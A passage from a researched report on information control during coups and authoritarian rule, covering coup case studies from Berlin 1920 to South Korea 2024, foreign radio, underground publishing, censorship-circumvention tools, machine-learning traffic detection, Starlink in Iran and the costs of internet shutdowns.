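A government that frightens people into silence loses information about what they think. Deleting posts need not have this effect, because an automated system reads each post before removing it and can count complaints, record who made them and report both to officials. The profiling that Cao and colleagues found fits this use. AI could therefore let a ruler hide discontent from the public and still measure it, which was difficult when thousands of hurried reviewers deleted the posts.

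Self-censorship is a harder problem, because the software can't read complaints that people keep to themselves, and a ruler could mistake their silence for support. Law gives the example of people who protested China's covid restrictions by holding up blank sheets of paper. Censors had little reason to look for blank paper beforehand, and a model trained on past dissent would have had the same difficulty.

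More data may not help if officials reward the wrong thing. The Stasi promoted officers partly for how many informants they recruited and how often they met them, so its files filled with reports of doubtful value. An AI system could produce the same problem on a larger scale if officials judged it by how many posts it removed or how many suspects it found. Informants at least sometimes heard private conversations, where people might be more honest than in messages they expected the government to read.

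## How have attempted coups lost control of information?

Failed plotters have usually seized the best-known broadcaster but left another channel open, which someone with recognised authority has used to tell soldiers, officials and the public not to obey the plotters. These messages seem to have worked mainly by prompting people who already opposed the coup to act. Governments fell despite having an open channel when the army was united against them.

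### Berlin, 1920

In the Kapp Putsch, right-wing troops occupied Berlin on 13 March 1920 and installed Wolfgang Kapp, an official, as chancellor. Most of the army supported them or stayed neutral. But the ministers had escaped, and the plotters did not control the trade unions.

When Wolfgang Kapp tried to seize power in Germany in 1920, the government called for a general strike, and the unions and several parties took up the call the same day. Zunes (2017), in *Civil Resistance Against Coups*, reports that up to 12 million workers walked out. Berlin lost its gas, water and electricity. The banks refused to give the plotters money, and the plotters could not find secretaries to type their memos. The strike also stopped the city's newspapers, and Germany had no public radio yet, so Kapp had trouble reaching the public. He gave up after four days.

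### Algiers, 1961

On the night of 21 April 1961, four French generals seized Algiers to stop President Charles de Gaulle negotiating independence for Algeria. They arrested commanders loyal to the government and took over the city's radio stations and newspapers. About half a million soldiers, most of France's armed forces, were stationed in Algeria.

The generals who led the 1961 coup in Algiers could not silence broadcasts from France. On the evening of 23 April, nearly two days into the coup, de Gaulle spoke on television and radio and forbade every soldier to obey the generals. Conscripts in Algeria heard him on transistor radios, which were small and cheap enough to keep in a barracks. Loyalists also copied out the speech and passed it round.

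Most conscripts then stayed in their barracks. Mid-level officers misplaced the generals' orders, and pilots flew more than half the fighters and transport planes back to France, according to Zunes. The coup leaders abandoned their posts on the evening of 25 April.

De Gaulle's speech had a receptive audience. Few conscripts wanted to prolong the war, and in a referendum that January about 75% of voters in mainland France had backed his policy of letting Algeria decide its future. The speech also gave soldiers permission to disobey a colonel, and every soldier knew the others had heard it too.

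### Madrid, 1981

On the evening of 23 February 1981, about 200 Civil Guards under Antonio Tejero stormed Spain's parliament and took nearly the whole government hostage. In Valencia, General Jaime Milans del Bosch put tanks on the streets. Soldiers occupied the state broadcaster's headquarters but left the same evening, and the plotters did not seize the royal palace or cut its telephones.

King Juan Carlos spent the evening phoning regional commanders. Shortly after 1 am, nearly seven hours after the storming, state television showed him in uniform, condemning the coup. Milans withdrew his tanks before dawn, and Tejero surrendered around midday.

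By the time the king's broadcast went out, most of the regional commanders had already told him that they would obey him, and only Milans had sent out tanks. The broadcast made the commanders' private promises public, so anyone still waiting to join the coup if it looked likely to succeed could see that it wouldn't. Singh told WNYC Studios that the king defeated the coup with the broadcast, but this probably overstates its effect.

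### Moscow, 1991

Hardline Communist leaders detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, on 18 August 1991. The next morning they announced a state of emergency, banned critical newspapers and sent armoured divisions into Moscow. They controlled central television but left most telephones working and didn't arrest Boris Yeltsin, who had won the Russian republic's presidential election two months earlier.

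Within hours of the start of the August 1991 Soviet coup attempt, Boris Yeltsin climbed onto a tank, declared the plotters' orders unlawful and called for a general strike. His words spread by leaflet, fax and Relcom, an early computer network that linked several hundred Soviet institutions and had a connection abroad. Foreign stations such as the BBC and Radio Liberty broadcast them back into the country in Russian. Staff in the state media refused to repeat the plotters' announcements, and the main television news that evening showed Yeltsin on the tank.

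Relcom reached few people directly because hardly anyone had a computer. It probably mattered most to journalists and local officials who could pass the news on. Most workers ignored the strike call, but tens of thousands of people gathered in Moscow, whole army units changed sides, and the planned assault on the Russian parliament never happened. The coup collapsed on 21 August.

### Turkey, 2016

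The plotters' messages give an unusually detailed record of how Turkey's coup attempt failed. Officers in Istanbul coordinated through a WhatsApp group, and *Transcript of Turkey Coup Plotters WhatsApp Group* (@trbrtc and @hasavrat, 2016) provides an English translation. Messages from the first 90 minutes have exact times, but most later ones don't, so their order is less certain.

The group opened at 21:15 on 15 July. By 22:45 its members had reported taking the Bosphorus bridges, the entrance to Atatürk airport and the state broadcaster's radio station. Around midnight, a newsreader on state television read out their statement.

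The plotters had not captured President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, who was on holiday on the coast. Nor had they seized the commander of the Istanbul-based First Army, though they repeatedly asked each other whether anyone had. They had also left the private television channels on the air. At 23:01 one officer wrote that the prime minister was making a statement. A timeline from the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs puts the prime minister on television at 23:05, calling the events a coup attempt.

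The officers were soon demanding that someone silence the other channels. One asked for the air force to attack them and for tanks to fire at the antennas on Çamlıca hill. Another suggested cutting the lines that fed the antennas. Well after midnight, a colonel was still reporting, "Media is continuing." The officers had evidently planned how to take the state broadcaster but were improvising their response to the other channels.

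The plotters also made poor use of the broadcaster they held. Singh points out that their statement was anonymous and that a newsreader delivered it. A general who appears on television is staking his life on the outcome, so other officers have some reason to think he expects to win.

At 00:24, Erdoğan made a video call to CNN Türk, a private channel, and the presenter held her phone up to the camera while he told people to go to the squares and airports. Soldiers didn't take the channel off the air until about three hours later. Cutting the mobile internet might have stopped the call, but the plotters were using the same network for their WhatsApp group.

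Mosques provided another channel. Al-Monitor (2016) reports that before midnight Mehmet Görmez, head of the state's Religious Affairs Directorate, had ordered imams to go to their mosques and call people into the streets. The loudspeakers broadcast the *sala*, a prayer that traditionally announces a funeral. In many places, according to openDemocracy, announcements then urged people to defend their president and the will of the nation. Turkey has tens of thousands of mosques, far more than a few thousand soldiers could silence.

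In Sakarya province, the plotters' commander reported that mosques were drawing crowds and that the gendarmerie's regional chief of staff had told his men to ignore the plotters' orders. The commander asked for air support. Later he wrote that the police and the crowd had joined forces, and his superior told him to withdraw if he couldn't keep control.

Most of the Turkish army never joined the coup attempt. The Moshe Dayan Center's *Turkey's Long Month* estimates that about 1.5% of its members took part, without the support of senior officers. The plotters tried to hide this by presenting their orders as the General Staff's. The commander of the Second Corps refused to send his units anyway, and the Aegean Army's headquarters phoned units and told them to wait for its own orders. A false announcement from an AI adviser could be checked in the same way. One plotter also complained that people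 were trying to sway his soldiers with online reports that the chief of the General Staff was under arrest, and asked whether anything could be done.

Soldiers on one of the Bosphorus bridges surrendered soon after dawn. More than 200 people had died.

### South Korea, 2024

Yoon Suk Yeol was already South Korea's president when he tried to seize unchecked power, so he started with more authority than the Turkish officers did. At about 10:30 pm on 3 December 2024, he declared martial law on live television. His decree banned political activity and put the media under military control. He sent troops and police to the National Assembly and to election offices.

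Yoon had told few people beforehand. *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon* (Kim, 2026) reports that he called 11 cabinet members to his office shortly before the broadcast, and that several have testified he informed them of his decision instead of consulting them. He called the other nine too late or not at all. This secrecy preserved the surprise but left little time to prepare. Television, telephones and the internet kept working. According to prosecutors, the interior minister passed on an order to cut power and water to several critical news organisations, but nobody carried it out.

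Within about half an hour, the opposition leader Lee Jae Myung was livestreaming on YouTube from a car, asking people to come to the Assembly. He then filmed himself climbing its fence. Han Dong-hoon, the leader of Yoon's party, publicly called the declaration wrong. Thousands of people gathered outside. Police let legislators through the gates for about half an hour, then closed them again. Other legislators climbed the fence. Inside, staff piled furniture against the doors to hold back the soldiers.

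At about 1 am, all 190 Assembly members present, including 18 from Yoon's party, voted to end martial law. The constitution requires a president to lift martial law if a majority of the Assembly's 300 members ask him to. Yoon's cabinet lifted it at about 4:30 am, six hours after it began.

The Assembly's members needed only 151 votes, whereas Erdoğan had needed to bring out millions of people. Yoon's broadcast had told every member what was happening, and most would have known where to go without Lee's livestream. Cutting the phones might still have delayed some of them, and an hour or two could have mattered because soldiers were already in the building.

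The livestreams and television pictures may have had more effect on the soldiers, who knew the whole country was watching. Many of them moved slowly and avoided using force. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office in April 2025, it attributed the National Assembly's quick vote to lift martial law to the resistance of citizens and the passive way soldiers and police had carried out their orders. The effect of the cameras is hard to separate from the soldiers' own doubts about what they were doing.

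On 19 February 2026, the Seoul Central District Court sentenced Yoon to life in prison for leading an insurrection, as Verfassungsblog's *The Price of Constitutional Subversion* (2026) describes. The court found that he had sent the troops to paralyse the Assembly and arrest leading politicians, according to The Korea Times' *Special counsel again seeks death penalty for ex-President Yoon over martial law* (2026). Prosecutors asked for the death penalty again on appeal. The appeal court is due to rule on 26 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Seoul High Court Sets Jan. 26, 2027, Ruling in Yoon Appeal* (2026).

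Another case suggests that Yoon began trying to shape what the public believed two months before he declared martial law. Prosecutors accused him of sending drones over Pyongyang around October 2024 to provoke North Korea and create a pretext for martial law. On 4 December 2026, the Seoul High Court reduced his sentence in that case from 30 years to 23, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's appellate court cuts ex-president Yoon's sentence to 23 years* (2026).

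In July 2026 the Supreme Court upheld a separate seven-year sentence for Yoon, partly for bypassing the cabinet and falsifying the martial law proclamation to hide it. The court also confirmed his acquittal on a charge of lying about having planned a proper cabinet meeting, because it found the evidence too weak (The Korea Times, *Supreme Court confirms ex-President Yoon's acquittal in perjury case*, 2026).

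JURIST's *Former South Korea PM sentenced to 23 years* reports that a district court gave Yoon Suk Yeol's prime minister, Han Duck-soo, 23 years in prison for his part in the insurrection. Han's case had reached the Supreme Court by November 2026.

### When the channel made little difference

Plotters in Gabon gained almost nothing by seizing the state broadcaster. Early on 7 January 2019, while President Ali Bongo was abroad recovering from a stroke, a lieutenant and a few other soldiers took over the state radio station, declared him unfit to rule and called on the army and the public to rise up. Hardly anyone joined them. Security forces stormed the building within hours, killed two of the plotters and arrested the rest. The government also cut off the internet while defending itself against the coup.

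Gabon is consistent with Singh's theory, since junior officers have trouble convincing anyone that they have already won. Egypt is harder to reconcile with the idea that an open channel protects a government. On 1 July 2013, the army gave President Mohamed Morsi two days to meet protesters' demands. According to the timeline in *Content and Network Dynamics Behind Egyptian Political Polarization on Twitter* (2014), he addressed the nation on 2 July and offered some concessions. General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi overthrew him the next day and shut down the television stations that supported him. Morsi had been able to tell the whole country his side, but the army was united against him and huge crowds wanted him gone. His supporters protested for weeks, until security forces killed hundreds of them in August.

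Chile's president, Salvador Allende, also got a message out on the morning of the coup of 11 September 1973, speaking on Radio Magallanes, one of the last friendly stations on the air. He told supporters to defend but not sacrifice themselves. The armed forces were united behind the coup, and by the afternoon Allende was dead and they were in control.

### Did the messages change anyone's mind?

In all six failed coups described first, people with real power were already opposing the plotters or holding back when the main rival message went out.

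| Attempt | Main rival message | Delay after the coup began | Already opposed or holding back | Time to collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany 1920 | Strike call | Same day | Escaped ministers, unions | 4 days |
| Algiers 1961 | De Gaulle's broadcast | Nearly 2 days | The navy, several army commanders | 4 days |
| Spain 1981 | King's broadcast | Nearly 7 hours | Most regional commanders | About 18 hours |
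| Soviet Union 1991 | Yeltsin's appeal | A few hours | The Russian and Baltic governments | Under 3 days |
| Turkey 2016 | Erdoğan's video call | About 2.5 hours | Most senior commanders, many police | Overnight |
| South Korea 2024 | Lee's livestream | About half an hour | The parliamentary majority, Yoon's own party leader | 6 hours |

The generals in Algiers had almost two days before de Gaulle spoke, but several commanders still declined to join them in that time. This is evidence that the messages did not decide the outcome, because plotters should otherwise have gained a lot from any delay.

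The plotters' weakness may also explain why the messages got through. Officers with only 1.5% of the army can't occupy every television station, and plotters who fail to capture the president are probably making other mistakes too. Esen and Gumuscu (2017) judge that the attempt was weaker from the outset than earlier Turkish coups. A stronger group might have kept Erdoğan off the air, but it might also have won even if he had appeared.

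Turkey offers the best evidence on how much a message can add to protest turnout. KONDA's *The July 15th Coup Attempt* (2016) describes a survey of 2,676 people, taken three weeks later, on whether and when they had gone out to protest. About 13% said they had gone out on the night of the coup attempt before Erdoğan's call, and 27% said they had gone out after it. These figures are much too high. KONDA calculates that they would mean 20 to 25 million people on the streets, which it considers physically impossible.

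The spreading news might have brought out more people in the later hours even without the call, but it probably doesn't explain the whole increase. If it did, turnout should have grown among supporters of every party, and the survey shows that it did not.

| Party supported | Went out before the call | Went out after the call, same night |
|---|---|---|
| AKP (Erdoğan's party) | 14% | 39% |
| MHP (nationalist) | 24% | 25% |
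| CHP (main opposition) | 9% | 11% |
| HDP (pro-Kurdish) | 6% | 4% |

Only AKP supporters were much more likely to have gone out after the call than before it. This suggests that Erdoğan brought people onto the streets, and that nearly all of them already supported him. Some of his supporters may have wanted to say they had answered his call even if they hadn't, which would exaggerate the difference.

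The people who went out earlier needed other channels. *Computational International Relations* (Ünver, 2018) examined location-tagged tweets from that night and found that religious networks mobilised before the AKP's own. In KONDA's survey, 65% of people first heard about the coup on television, 20% from friends or acquaintances, 9% on social media and 2% from the mosques. The mosques may have mattered more than the 2% figure suggests, since people who already knew about the coup could learn from them where to go and that their neighbours were going too.

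Most Turks probably did not learn of the coup from Erdoğan's call, although *Hashtag publics, networked framing and the July 2016 'coup' in Turkey* (Demirdis, Vicari and Reilly, 2023) states that they did. The prime minister had been on television more than an hour earlier, and a third of those who reported going out that night said they had left before the call.

Public opposition can in turn affect the armed forces. The Wilson Center's *The People Who Stood Straight* argues that the Turkish crowds encouraged the security forces to act against the plotters. But some commanders had refused to cooperate before any large crowd formed, so the crowds can't have caused all the resistance within the army.

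### Zunes's study of civil resistance

Zunes gives ordinary people more of the credit. He examined 12 countries where the public played a part in resisting or prompting a coup. In six of them, including France and the Soviet Union, resistance stopped or reversed a coup. Five of these cases took between three and 16 days. In Honduras in 2009 and the Maldives in 2012, large protests failed. The other four are mainly cases where the army removed a ruler after an uprising against him.

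His main argument is that holding government buildings is different from governing, because new rulers need clerks, technicians, police and local officials to obey them. Protests show that the public is opposed, but in his view the refusal to cooperate left the plotters powerless. Even in the successful cases, only a small minority of the population was active.

Zunes concludes that civil resistance was by far the most critical factor in the collapse of these coups. His cases can't establish this, because he selected coups that people resisted and so can't compare them with similar coups that nobody resisted. In several of his successes, parts of the armed forces also turned against the plotters. After the presidential guard seized power in Burkina Faso in 2015, protesters blocked roads and went on strike, and the head of the interim parliament urged them on from an improvised FM station.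 But the regular army also marched on the capital to disarm the guard. Zunes says he wants to encourage people to resist coups, and his publisher exists to promote nonviolent resistance.

He criticises Singh for playing down the role of civilians, though the two accounts are partly compatible. If officers want to back the winner, seeing people across a city ignore the plotters' orders helps them judge who will win.

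In the two failures, Honduras and the Maldives, civilians led the takeover and made it look legal, which made it easier for people at home and abroad to accept. Yoon's martial law also looked legal, but the Assembly could remove that appearance with a single vote, after which soldiers had a much weaker excuse for continuing to obey him.

### What the failed coups had in common

These six coups can't show how often an open channel defeats a coup, because they are well known partly for having failed in this way. Chile's coup had several of the same features and succeeded. A fairer test would take every coup attempt over several decades, record whether a rival message got out before the result was clear, and compare the outcomes for plotters of similar strength.

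With that caution, the failures suggest that having several channels helps most when different people run them by different means. Turkey had private television, mobile phones and mosque loudspeakers, and seizing one did little to silence the others. A dozen television stations that all depend on one transmitter would give much less protection. Sometimes a single channel is enough if the plotters can't reach it, as with broadcasts from France to Algeria.

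The audience already recognised the speakers' right to give orders or lead. Most spoke within hours, while commanders were still undecided. They could do so only because they were free. The Soviet plotters detained Gorbachev but not Yeltsin, and Tejero captured nearly the whole Spanish government but not the king. Having more than one person who can speak for the legitimate government may matter as much as having more than one television station.

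Each coup also depended on people who could refuse to cooperate. German bank officials withheld money, French pilots flew their aircraft away, Soviet journalists broadcast Yeltsin's speech, and a Turkish corps commander kept his units in barracks. These cases support Forethought's claim that human reluctance has been an important check on power, although armed opposition also mattered, particularly in Turkey, where police fought the plotters. De Gaulle's speech would have been far less effective if the generals' aircraft had not needed pilots.

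## What has worked against lasting censorship and shutdowns?

Foreign radio and circumvention tools have brought forbidden news to millions of people, but there is much less evidence that they changed who held power. Circumvention tools, which let people reach blocked content or get online during a shutdown, mostly need some working connection, so they work poorly in blackouts like Iran's. Satellite terminals avoid that problem, but few people own one, and one company runs most of them.

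### Foreign radio in the Soviet bloc

The BBC and Voice of America broadcast in Russian from the 1940s. Two other American stations, Radio Free Europe and Radio Liberty, reported mainly on their listeners' own countries, with émigré staff. The CIA secretly funded both until the early 1970s.

Western stations couldn't run surveys inside the Soviet Union, so between 1972 and 1990 interviewers questioned more than 50,000 Soviet citizens travelling abroad. These travellers were more urban, better educated and more likely to be Communist Party members than the average citizen, so Radio Liberty's researchers used a computer model to adjust the results to the whole population. They estimated that the stations reached about a quarter of Soviet adults in a typical week during the 1980s.

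The adjustment couldn't correct for everything, since people the state trusted to travel might listen less than others of the same age and education, or might hide the habit from a stranger. But after the Cold War, researchers saw surveys that communist governments had kept secret, and the results were broadly similar, so the estimate is probably about right.

Soviet engineers jammed Western radio broadcasts by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. By the late 1950s they had well over a thousand jamming transmitters, and by some accounts the state spent more on jamming than on its own broadcasting. Jamming worked well in the centres of large cities but poorly in the countryside, where people could often find a clear frequency. The Soviet government stopped jamming some stations when relations with the West improved, but resumed in August 1968, when it invaded Czechoslovakia, and in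 August 1980, when strikes spread across Poland. It stopped jamming Radio Liberty only in late 1988.

The Polish strikes of 1980 are some of the best evidence that foreign radio can have a political effect despite censorship. The government cut telephone lines to Gdańsk, where shipyard workers were on strike, and the official media reported little. Radio Free Europe got reports from dissidents in Warsaw and broadcast them across Poland. Strikes spread to hundreds of workplaces, and within weeks the government agreed to allow independent trade unions. Poles also got news from travellers and couriers, so nobody knows how far the strikes would have spread without the radio.

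Radio could also do harm. In 1956, some Radio Free Europe broadcasts encouraged Hungarian rebels to keep fighting, and critics accused the station of leading them to expect Western troops who never came.

Evidence from East Germany suggests that foreign media can even increase support for a regime. Most East Germans could watch West German television, but people around Dresden lived too far from the transmitters. The political scientists Holger Kern and Jens Hainmueller compared the two groups using surveys from the late 1980s, and found that young people who could watch West German television were more satisfied with the regime. Viewers mostly wanted entertainment, and getting it probably made life in East Germany more bearable. In later work, Kern and colleagues found no sign that Western television increased protest in 1989.

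These findings show that a large audience isn't evidence of a large political effect. Radio Free Europe may still have been useful, because a station that reports on local strikes differs a lot from one that shows American soap operas.

### Underground publishing

Soviet dissidents typed banned texts through several sheets of carbon paper, and readers typed further copies. These copies reached few people directly, but a text reached many more when someone smuggled it abroad and Radio Liberty read it on air, so the two methods depended on each other.

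Poland's underground press was much larger. In December 1981, General Wojciech Jaruzelski declared martial law, cut telephone service and interned thousands of activists from the trade union Solidarity. Solidarity's supporters then published hundreds of underground papers. The best known, *Tygodnik Mazowsze*, had a print run of tens of thousands of copies per issue.

Poland's underground newspapers helped Solidarity survive as an organisation, so the government had someone to negotiate with in 1989, when the economy was failing and the Soviet Union no longer seemed willing to intervene. They didn't stop Jaruzelski from consolidating power, and he stayed in charge for most of the decade. Printing needed paper, ink, hiding places and people willing to risk prison, which Solidarity could supply because it had about ten million members before martial law.

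### How circumvention tools hide

Most circumvention tools encrypt a user's traffic and send it through a computer abroad, which fetches the blocked page. The censor can't read the traffic but can block it after identifying the foreign computer as part of a circumvention service. Developers therefore try to disguise the traffic as something the censor doesn't want to block.

One method, domain fronting, relies on large cloud companies that host thousands of services. The censor sees a connection to a popular site, but the encrypted request inside it is for a different service at the same company. To block the hidden service, the censor may have to block the popular site too. Snowflake, a tool for reaching the anonymity network Tor, uses temporary connections through volunteers' web browsers. These connections look like video calls, and the volunteers' addresses change too often for a censor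 to list them all.

In 2018, the messaging app Telegram moved its traffic onto Amazon's and Google's clouds to get around a Russian ban. The regulator blocked millions of the companies' IP addresses, which disrupted shops and other unrelated businesses, but Telegram mostly kept working. Russia lifted the ban in 2020. But Google and Amazon also stopped allowing domain fronting in 2018, so the method works only as long as cloud companies permit it.

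By March 2026, Russia was blocking Telegram again. Since the earlier block, it had installed better filtering equipment and built up domestic services, so blocking foreign ones did less damage to its economy.

### How many people use them

Psiphon, a Canadian tool for bypassing censorship, had more than 9.5 million users in Iran on 30 January 2026, over a tenth of the population, according to Psiphon's *To Russians with Love* (2026). About half of its traffic to Iran passed through phones and home connections that Iranians abroad had volunteered. Around 200,000 of them signed up in two weeks.

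Psiphon published these figures while recruiting volunteers, and the 30 January record came several days after the worst of the shutdown. The record therefore shows how many people Psiphon can serve when the internet is heavily filtered but working. Filter.Watch (2025) reports that Psiphon kept 1.5 million people online during the near-total shutdown of June 2025, about a third of its usual number.

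Snowflake is far smaller, with around 35,000 users a day worldwide, according to the blog Open Thinkering. The number of Iranians reaching Tor fell almost to zero during the January shutdown, and use of Snowflake's main server then tripled between 21 and 27 January, according to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), which raises money to run that server. Tor Project's *Anti-censorship team meeting notes, 2026-01-29* (2026) recorded that the surge had overloaded the volunteers' connections.

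During the second shutdown, Iran opened access to a few approved destinations, but this was not enough for Snowflake to work. When the shutdown largely ended on 26 May, the server's users nearly doubled at once.

Demand for circumvention tools is clearly high when people lose services they are used to. But Chinese students who had never read foreign news sites mostly ignored free access to them, so these tools are more promising against a new ruler than against an established one.

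### Detection by machine learning

Encryption hides the content of a connection but not the size and timing of its packets, the small chunks in which data travels. Software trained on examples can learn the patterns a particular tool produces. The filtering systems that Chinese firms export already use AI to look for unusual traffic.

The censor's main difficulty is that when circumvention is rare, most alarms are false, as in the surveillance example with ten threats among a million people. In 2024, the computer scientist Ryan Wails and colleagues showed that when one connection in 1,000 is circumvention, more than 94% of the alarms from leading detection methods are false. A censor who blocked every flagged connection would mostly cut off ordinary users.

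Wails and colleagues then found a way to avoid these false alarms. Their software scored each connection by how suspicious it looked, then combined the scores of many connections to the same foreign computer. A single suspicious connection is weak evidence, but a computer whose connections all look suspicious is probably a circumvention server. In tests on more than 60 million real connections, the method found every such server without a false alarm. A censor would probably do worse in practice, because developers would change their tools in response. Still, the result shows that the risk of false alarms doesn't protect a server that stays at one address for long.

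Recent designs let users move to another address when a censor blocks the one they are using. *Staying ahead of censors in 2025*, by the Tor developers meskio and shelikhoo (2025), describes Conjure, which borrows unused addresses from cooperating internet providers. Developers also need to know quickly which servers a censor has blocked. *Troll Patrol* (2026) examines whether falling use and anonymous reports from users can reveal this without constant testing.

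Censors often succeed with simpler methods. According to meskio and shelikhoo, WebTunnel, which disguises Tor traffic as ordinary web browsing, worked well in Russia for months until the authorities began listing most of its servers in June 2025. Tor then started handing out server addresses through Telegram, where they were harder to collect in bulk, but Russia later blocked Telegram, making that channel harder to reach. In March 2026, Russia apparently began recognising Snowflake by a fixed pattern in how it opens connections, and the developers responded by randomising the pattern.

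Censors and developers of circumvention tools have needed only weeks or months to respond to each other, so a tool's current success is weak evidence that it will work next year. Networks that carry only traffic to approved sites are harder to get around, because imitating ordinary traffic helps only if the tool can pass through one of those sites.

### Satellite internet in Iran

A Starlink terminal connects directly to a satellite, so Iran's central gateway can't block the connection. In 2022, Feldstein judged that satellite internet was rarely a workable answer to shutdowns. By January 2026, Iranians had smuggled in enough terminals to make a difference, and SpaceX, which owns Starlink, made the service free for them. *Elon Musk's SpaceX denied Iran used Starlink to attack the U.S.* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the US government helped smuggle in about 6,000 more in February.

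Owners shared their connections with neighbours. Filter.Watch's *Resilience Amid Isolation in Iran's 2026 Shutdown* (2026) estimates that volunteers used terminals to get thousands of people online during the January blackout. Even 50,000 terminals, each shared by 20 people, would have connected only about a million people, or little more than 1% of Iranians. A small number of connections can still be very useful for getting evidence out, since one person can upload videos that hundreds of others recorded, but they are less useful for organising a crowd.

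The Iranian government jammed Starlink's frequencies, and estimates of the effect vary widely. Euronews (2026) cites Filter.Watch's finding that up to 40% of data packets were lost in parts of Tehran. A widely repeated figure of 80% rests on anonymous user reports, as Militarnyi's *Persian Tales of a Thousand and One Starlinks* (2026) points out. bne IntelliNews' *Iranian GPS spoofing targets Starlink terminals, new research shows* (2026) describes data from one terminal that showed a steady 20% loss and false GPS signals, which can stop a terminal from determining its location. Losses like these can ruin a video call but still let messages through, because software resends lost packets.

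Iranian officials have given conflicting accounts of how well this worked. InternetUA's *Іран заявив про виведення з ладу терміналів Starlink під час протестів* (2026) reports that the head of the National Cyberspace Centre said the January operation against the terminals had fully succeeded. But on 30 September, a deputy communications minister said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026) interprets this as an attempt to deter people from buying terminals, which is plausible, but the admission is still unusual. Cutting the electricity might not work either. According to Rosson and Anthonio, when Thailand cut power and internet to criminal compounds in Myanmar in 2025, the compounds kept operating with generators and Starlink.

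Police may be a bigger threat to users than jamming. In Iran, owning a terminal can mean six months to two years in prison, and using one for "spying" could mean death. The authorities can trace the radio signals that terminals give off, and Supercluster describes drones searching over homes and a January raid on a villa where 14 young protesters had gathered to get online. *Iran's Crackdown on Starlink Sellers Hits Rare Link to Internet* (Prinsloo and Newman, 2026) reports that 46 people were arrested and 139 devices seized in the wartime shutdown. These numbers are small compared with the 6,000 terminals from the US alone, but each arrest may have frightened many other owners.

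Most of the 14 cuts to satellite service recorded in 2025 also relied on rules or confiscation, as in Myanmar. Syria's government confiscated devices that served more than 5,000 people, and the Houthis in Yemen ordered residents to hand theirs in. Tanzania's government included satellite service in its election shutdown order, Rosson and Anthonio report. Police who can find the terminals can confiscate them without the special equipment that jamming requires.

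### Dependence on one company

SpaceX can switch off any Starlink terminal and has shown that it can quickly change who gets service. In February 2026, it cut off Russian troops in Ukraine by limiting service to terminals on an approved list, according to *Iran used SpaceX's Starlink to command its forces and oversee drone attacks* (Ma, 2026). That autumn, Ukrainian forces reported that their own terminals had stopped working properly above 100 miles an hour, which made their drones easier to shoot down. Neither SpaceX nor the US government took responsibility.

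Iranian users could also lose service because of how others use it. The *Washington Post* reported in November that Iran's military had used Starlink during the war. SpaceX called the report "patently false", as Rogelberg notes. If armed forces can use smuggled terminals, the company will have a reason to shut them down, and it would be hard to do so without also cutting off dissidents.

A private company based far from the crisis can be useful when all the local operators have obeyed the ruler. But Starlink also disabled its service in Uganda when the regulator asked it to. Relying on such a company is a much weaker defence if the person seizing power controls it or governs the country where it is based.

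### Mesh messaging and shortwave

Mesh apps pass messages from phone to phone by Bluetooth or Wi-Fi, without the internet. Protesters in Hong Kong used one called Bridgefy in 2019 and 2020. A message can travel only where enough people nearby have the app, so mesh works better in a crowd than between cities. Mesh apps can also be insecure. In 2020, cryptographers at Royal Holloway, University of London, found that flaws in Bridgefy let an attacker read messages and identify users.

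In Iran, the domestic network was more useful. Filter.Watch estimates that volunteers used it to provide peer-to-peer messaging to hundreds of thousands of people, possibly millions. The messaging depended on the government keeping the network running for its own needs.

Broadcasters have also gone back to shortwave radio, which needs no network. In Arab News' *How Iranians are communicating through internet blackout*, one broadcaster's director said that shortwave is very hard to jam and that a cheap radio is enough to receive it. Soviet experience suggests that a government can jam it in city centres if it spends enough. Because a radio only receives, listeners are hard to trace but can't send anything back.

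### Courts and bans

Courts have sometimes ended a shutdown soon enough to matter. Zimbabwe's government cut the internet in January 2019 during protests over fuel prices. Six days later, the High Court ruled that the minister who ordered the shutdown had no authority to do so, and operators restored access. By then, the security forces had carried out much of their crackdown.

International courts have ruled against shutdowns, but only years after they happened. In 2020, the court of the West African bloc ECOWAS ruled that Togo had violated freedom of expression by shutting down the internet during protests in 2017. In 2025, it declared Senegal's 2023 shutdowns unlawful. Senegal had ordered them during unrest over the prosecution of the opposition leader Ousmane Sonko, who had become prime minister by the time the court ruled.

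Rosson and Anthonio report that the court has heard four such cases since 2020, concerning Togo, Senegal, Nigeria and Guinea. All but Senegal appear on Access Now's list of countries with shutdowns in 2025. Local authorities or armed groups may have imposed some of those shutdowns, and the three governments might have ordered more without the rulings. But the list gives little reason to think that governments obey the court once they feel threatened. The court also has no jurisdiction over some of the rulers who matter most here, because the juntas of Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger took their countries out of ECOWAS in January 2025.

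In 2025, after the fall of Sheikh Hasina, whose government had cut off nearly the whole country, Bangladesh proposed a law that would ban shutdowns "under any circumstance". Such a ban could give operators and their lawyers a reason to refuse an order, which would matter most on the first day of an executive coup. It would protect much less against a ruler who already controls the courts. No Bangladeshi government has yet had to decide whether to obey the ban while fighting for survival.

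### What shutdowns cost

Filter.Watch estimates that Iran's January shutdown cost 5 trillion tomans a day, or roughly $35 million at the market exchange rate of the time. At that daily cost, the second shutdown, which lasted nearly three months, would have cost about $3 billion. Cuba's 176 hours of disruption in July 2021 cost about $33 million, according to figures that Feldstein cites.

Estimates of the economic cost of shutdowns usually start from the size of the economy and assume that some share of it stops when the internet does. They can be too high, because people delay some purchases rather than cancel them, and too low, because they omit the losses from investors and skilled workers leaving for good.

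The economic cost of shutdowns hasn't stopped rulers who think they might lose power from imposing them. Iran's government, for example, accepted months of losses. Cost seems to have more influence on the kind of shutdown a government chooses. Filter.Watch describes Iran's selective reopening as a way to reduce the losses without giving up control, and Russia's approved list serves a similar purpose. Economic pressure may therefore lead to better-targeted censorship instead of a freer internet.

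Lack of money also limits the defenders. A circumvention service has to carry far more traffic in a crisis, when its users are least able to pay. In March 2025, the US government took most of Voice of America off the air and tried to end its funding of the Open Technology Fund, which had supported tools including Tor and Psiphon. The fund sued to get its money released. Rosson and Anthonio call that year's cuts catastrophic for the groups that fight shutdowns. Psiphon still reached its record in Iran ten months later, so the cuts didn't disable the largest tools, but smaller projects and new research may have suffered more. Nobody has measured how many users lost access.

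### Many operators and many cables

A shutdown order has to work on every network that connects to the outside world. If each operator has a 10% chance of refusing, whatever the others do, the chance that at least one refuses is 27% with three operators and 88% with 20.

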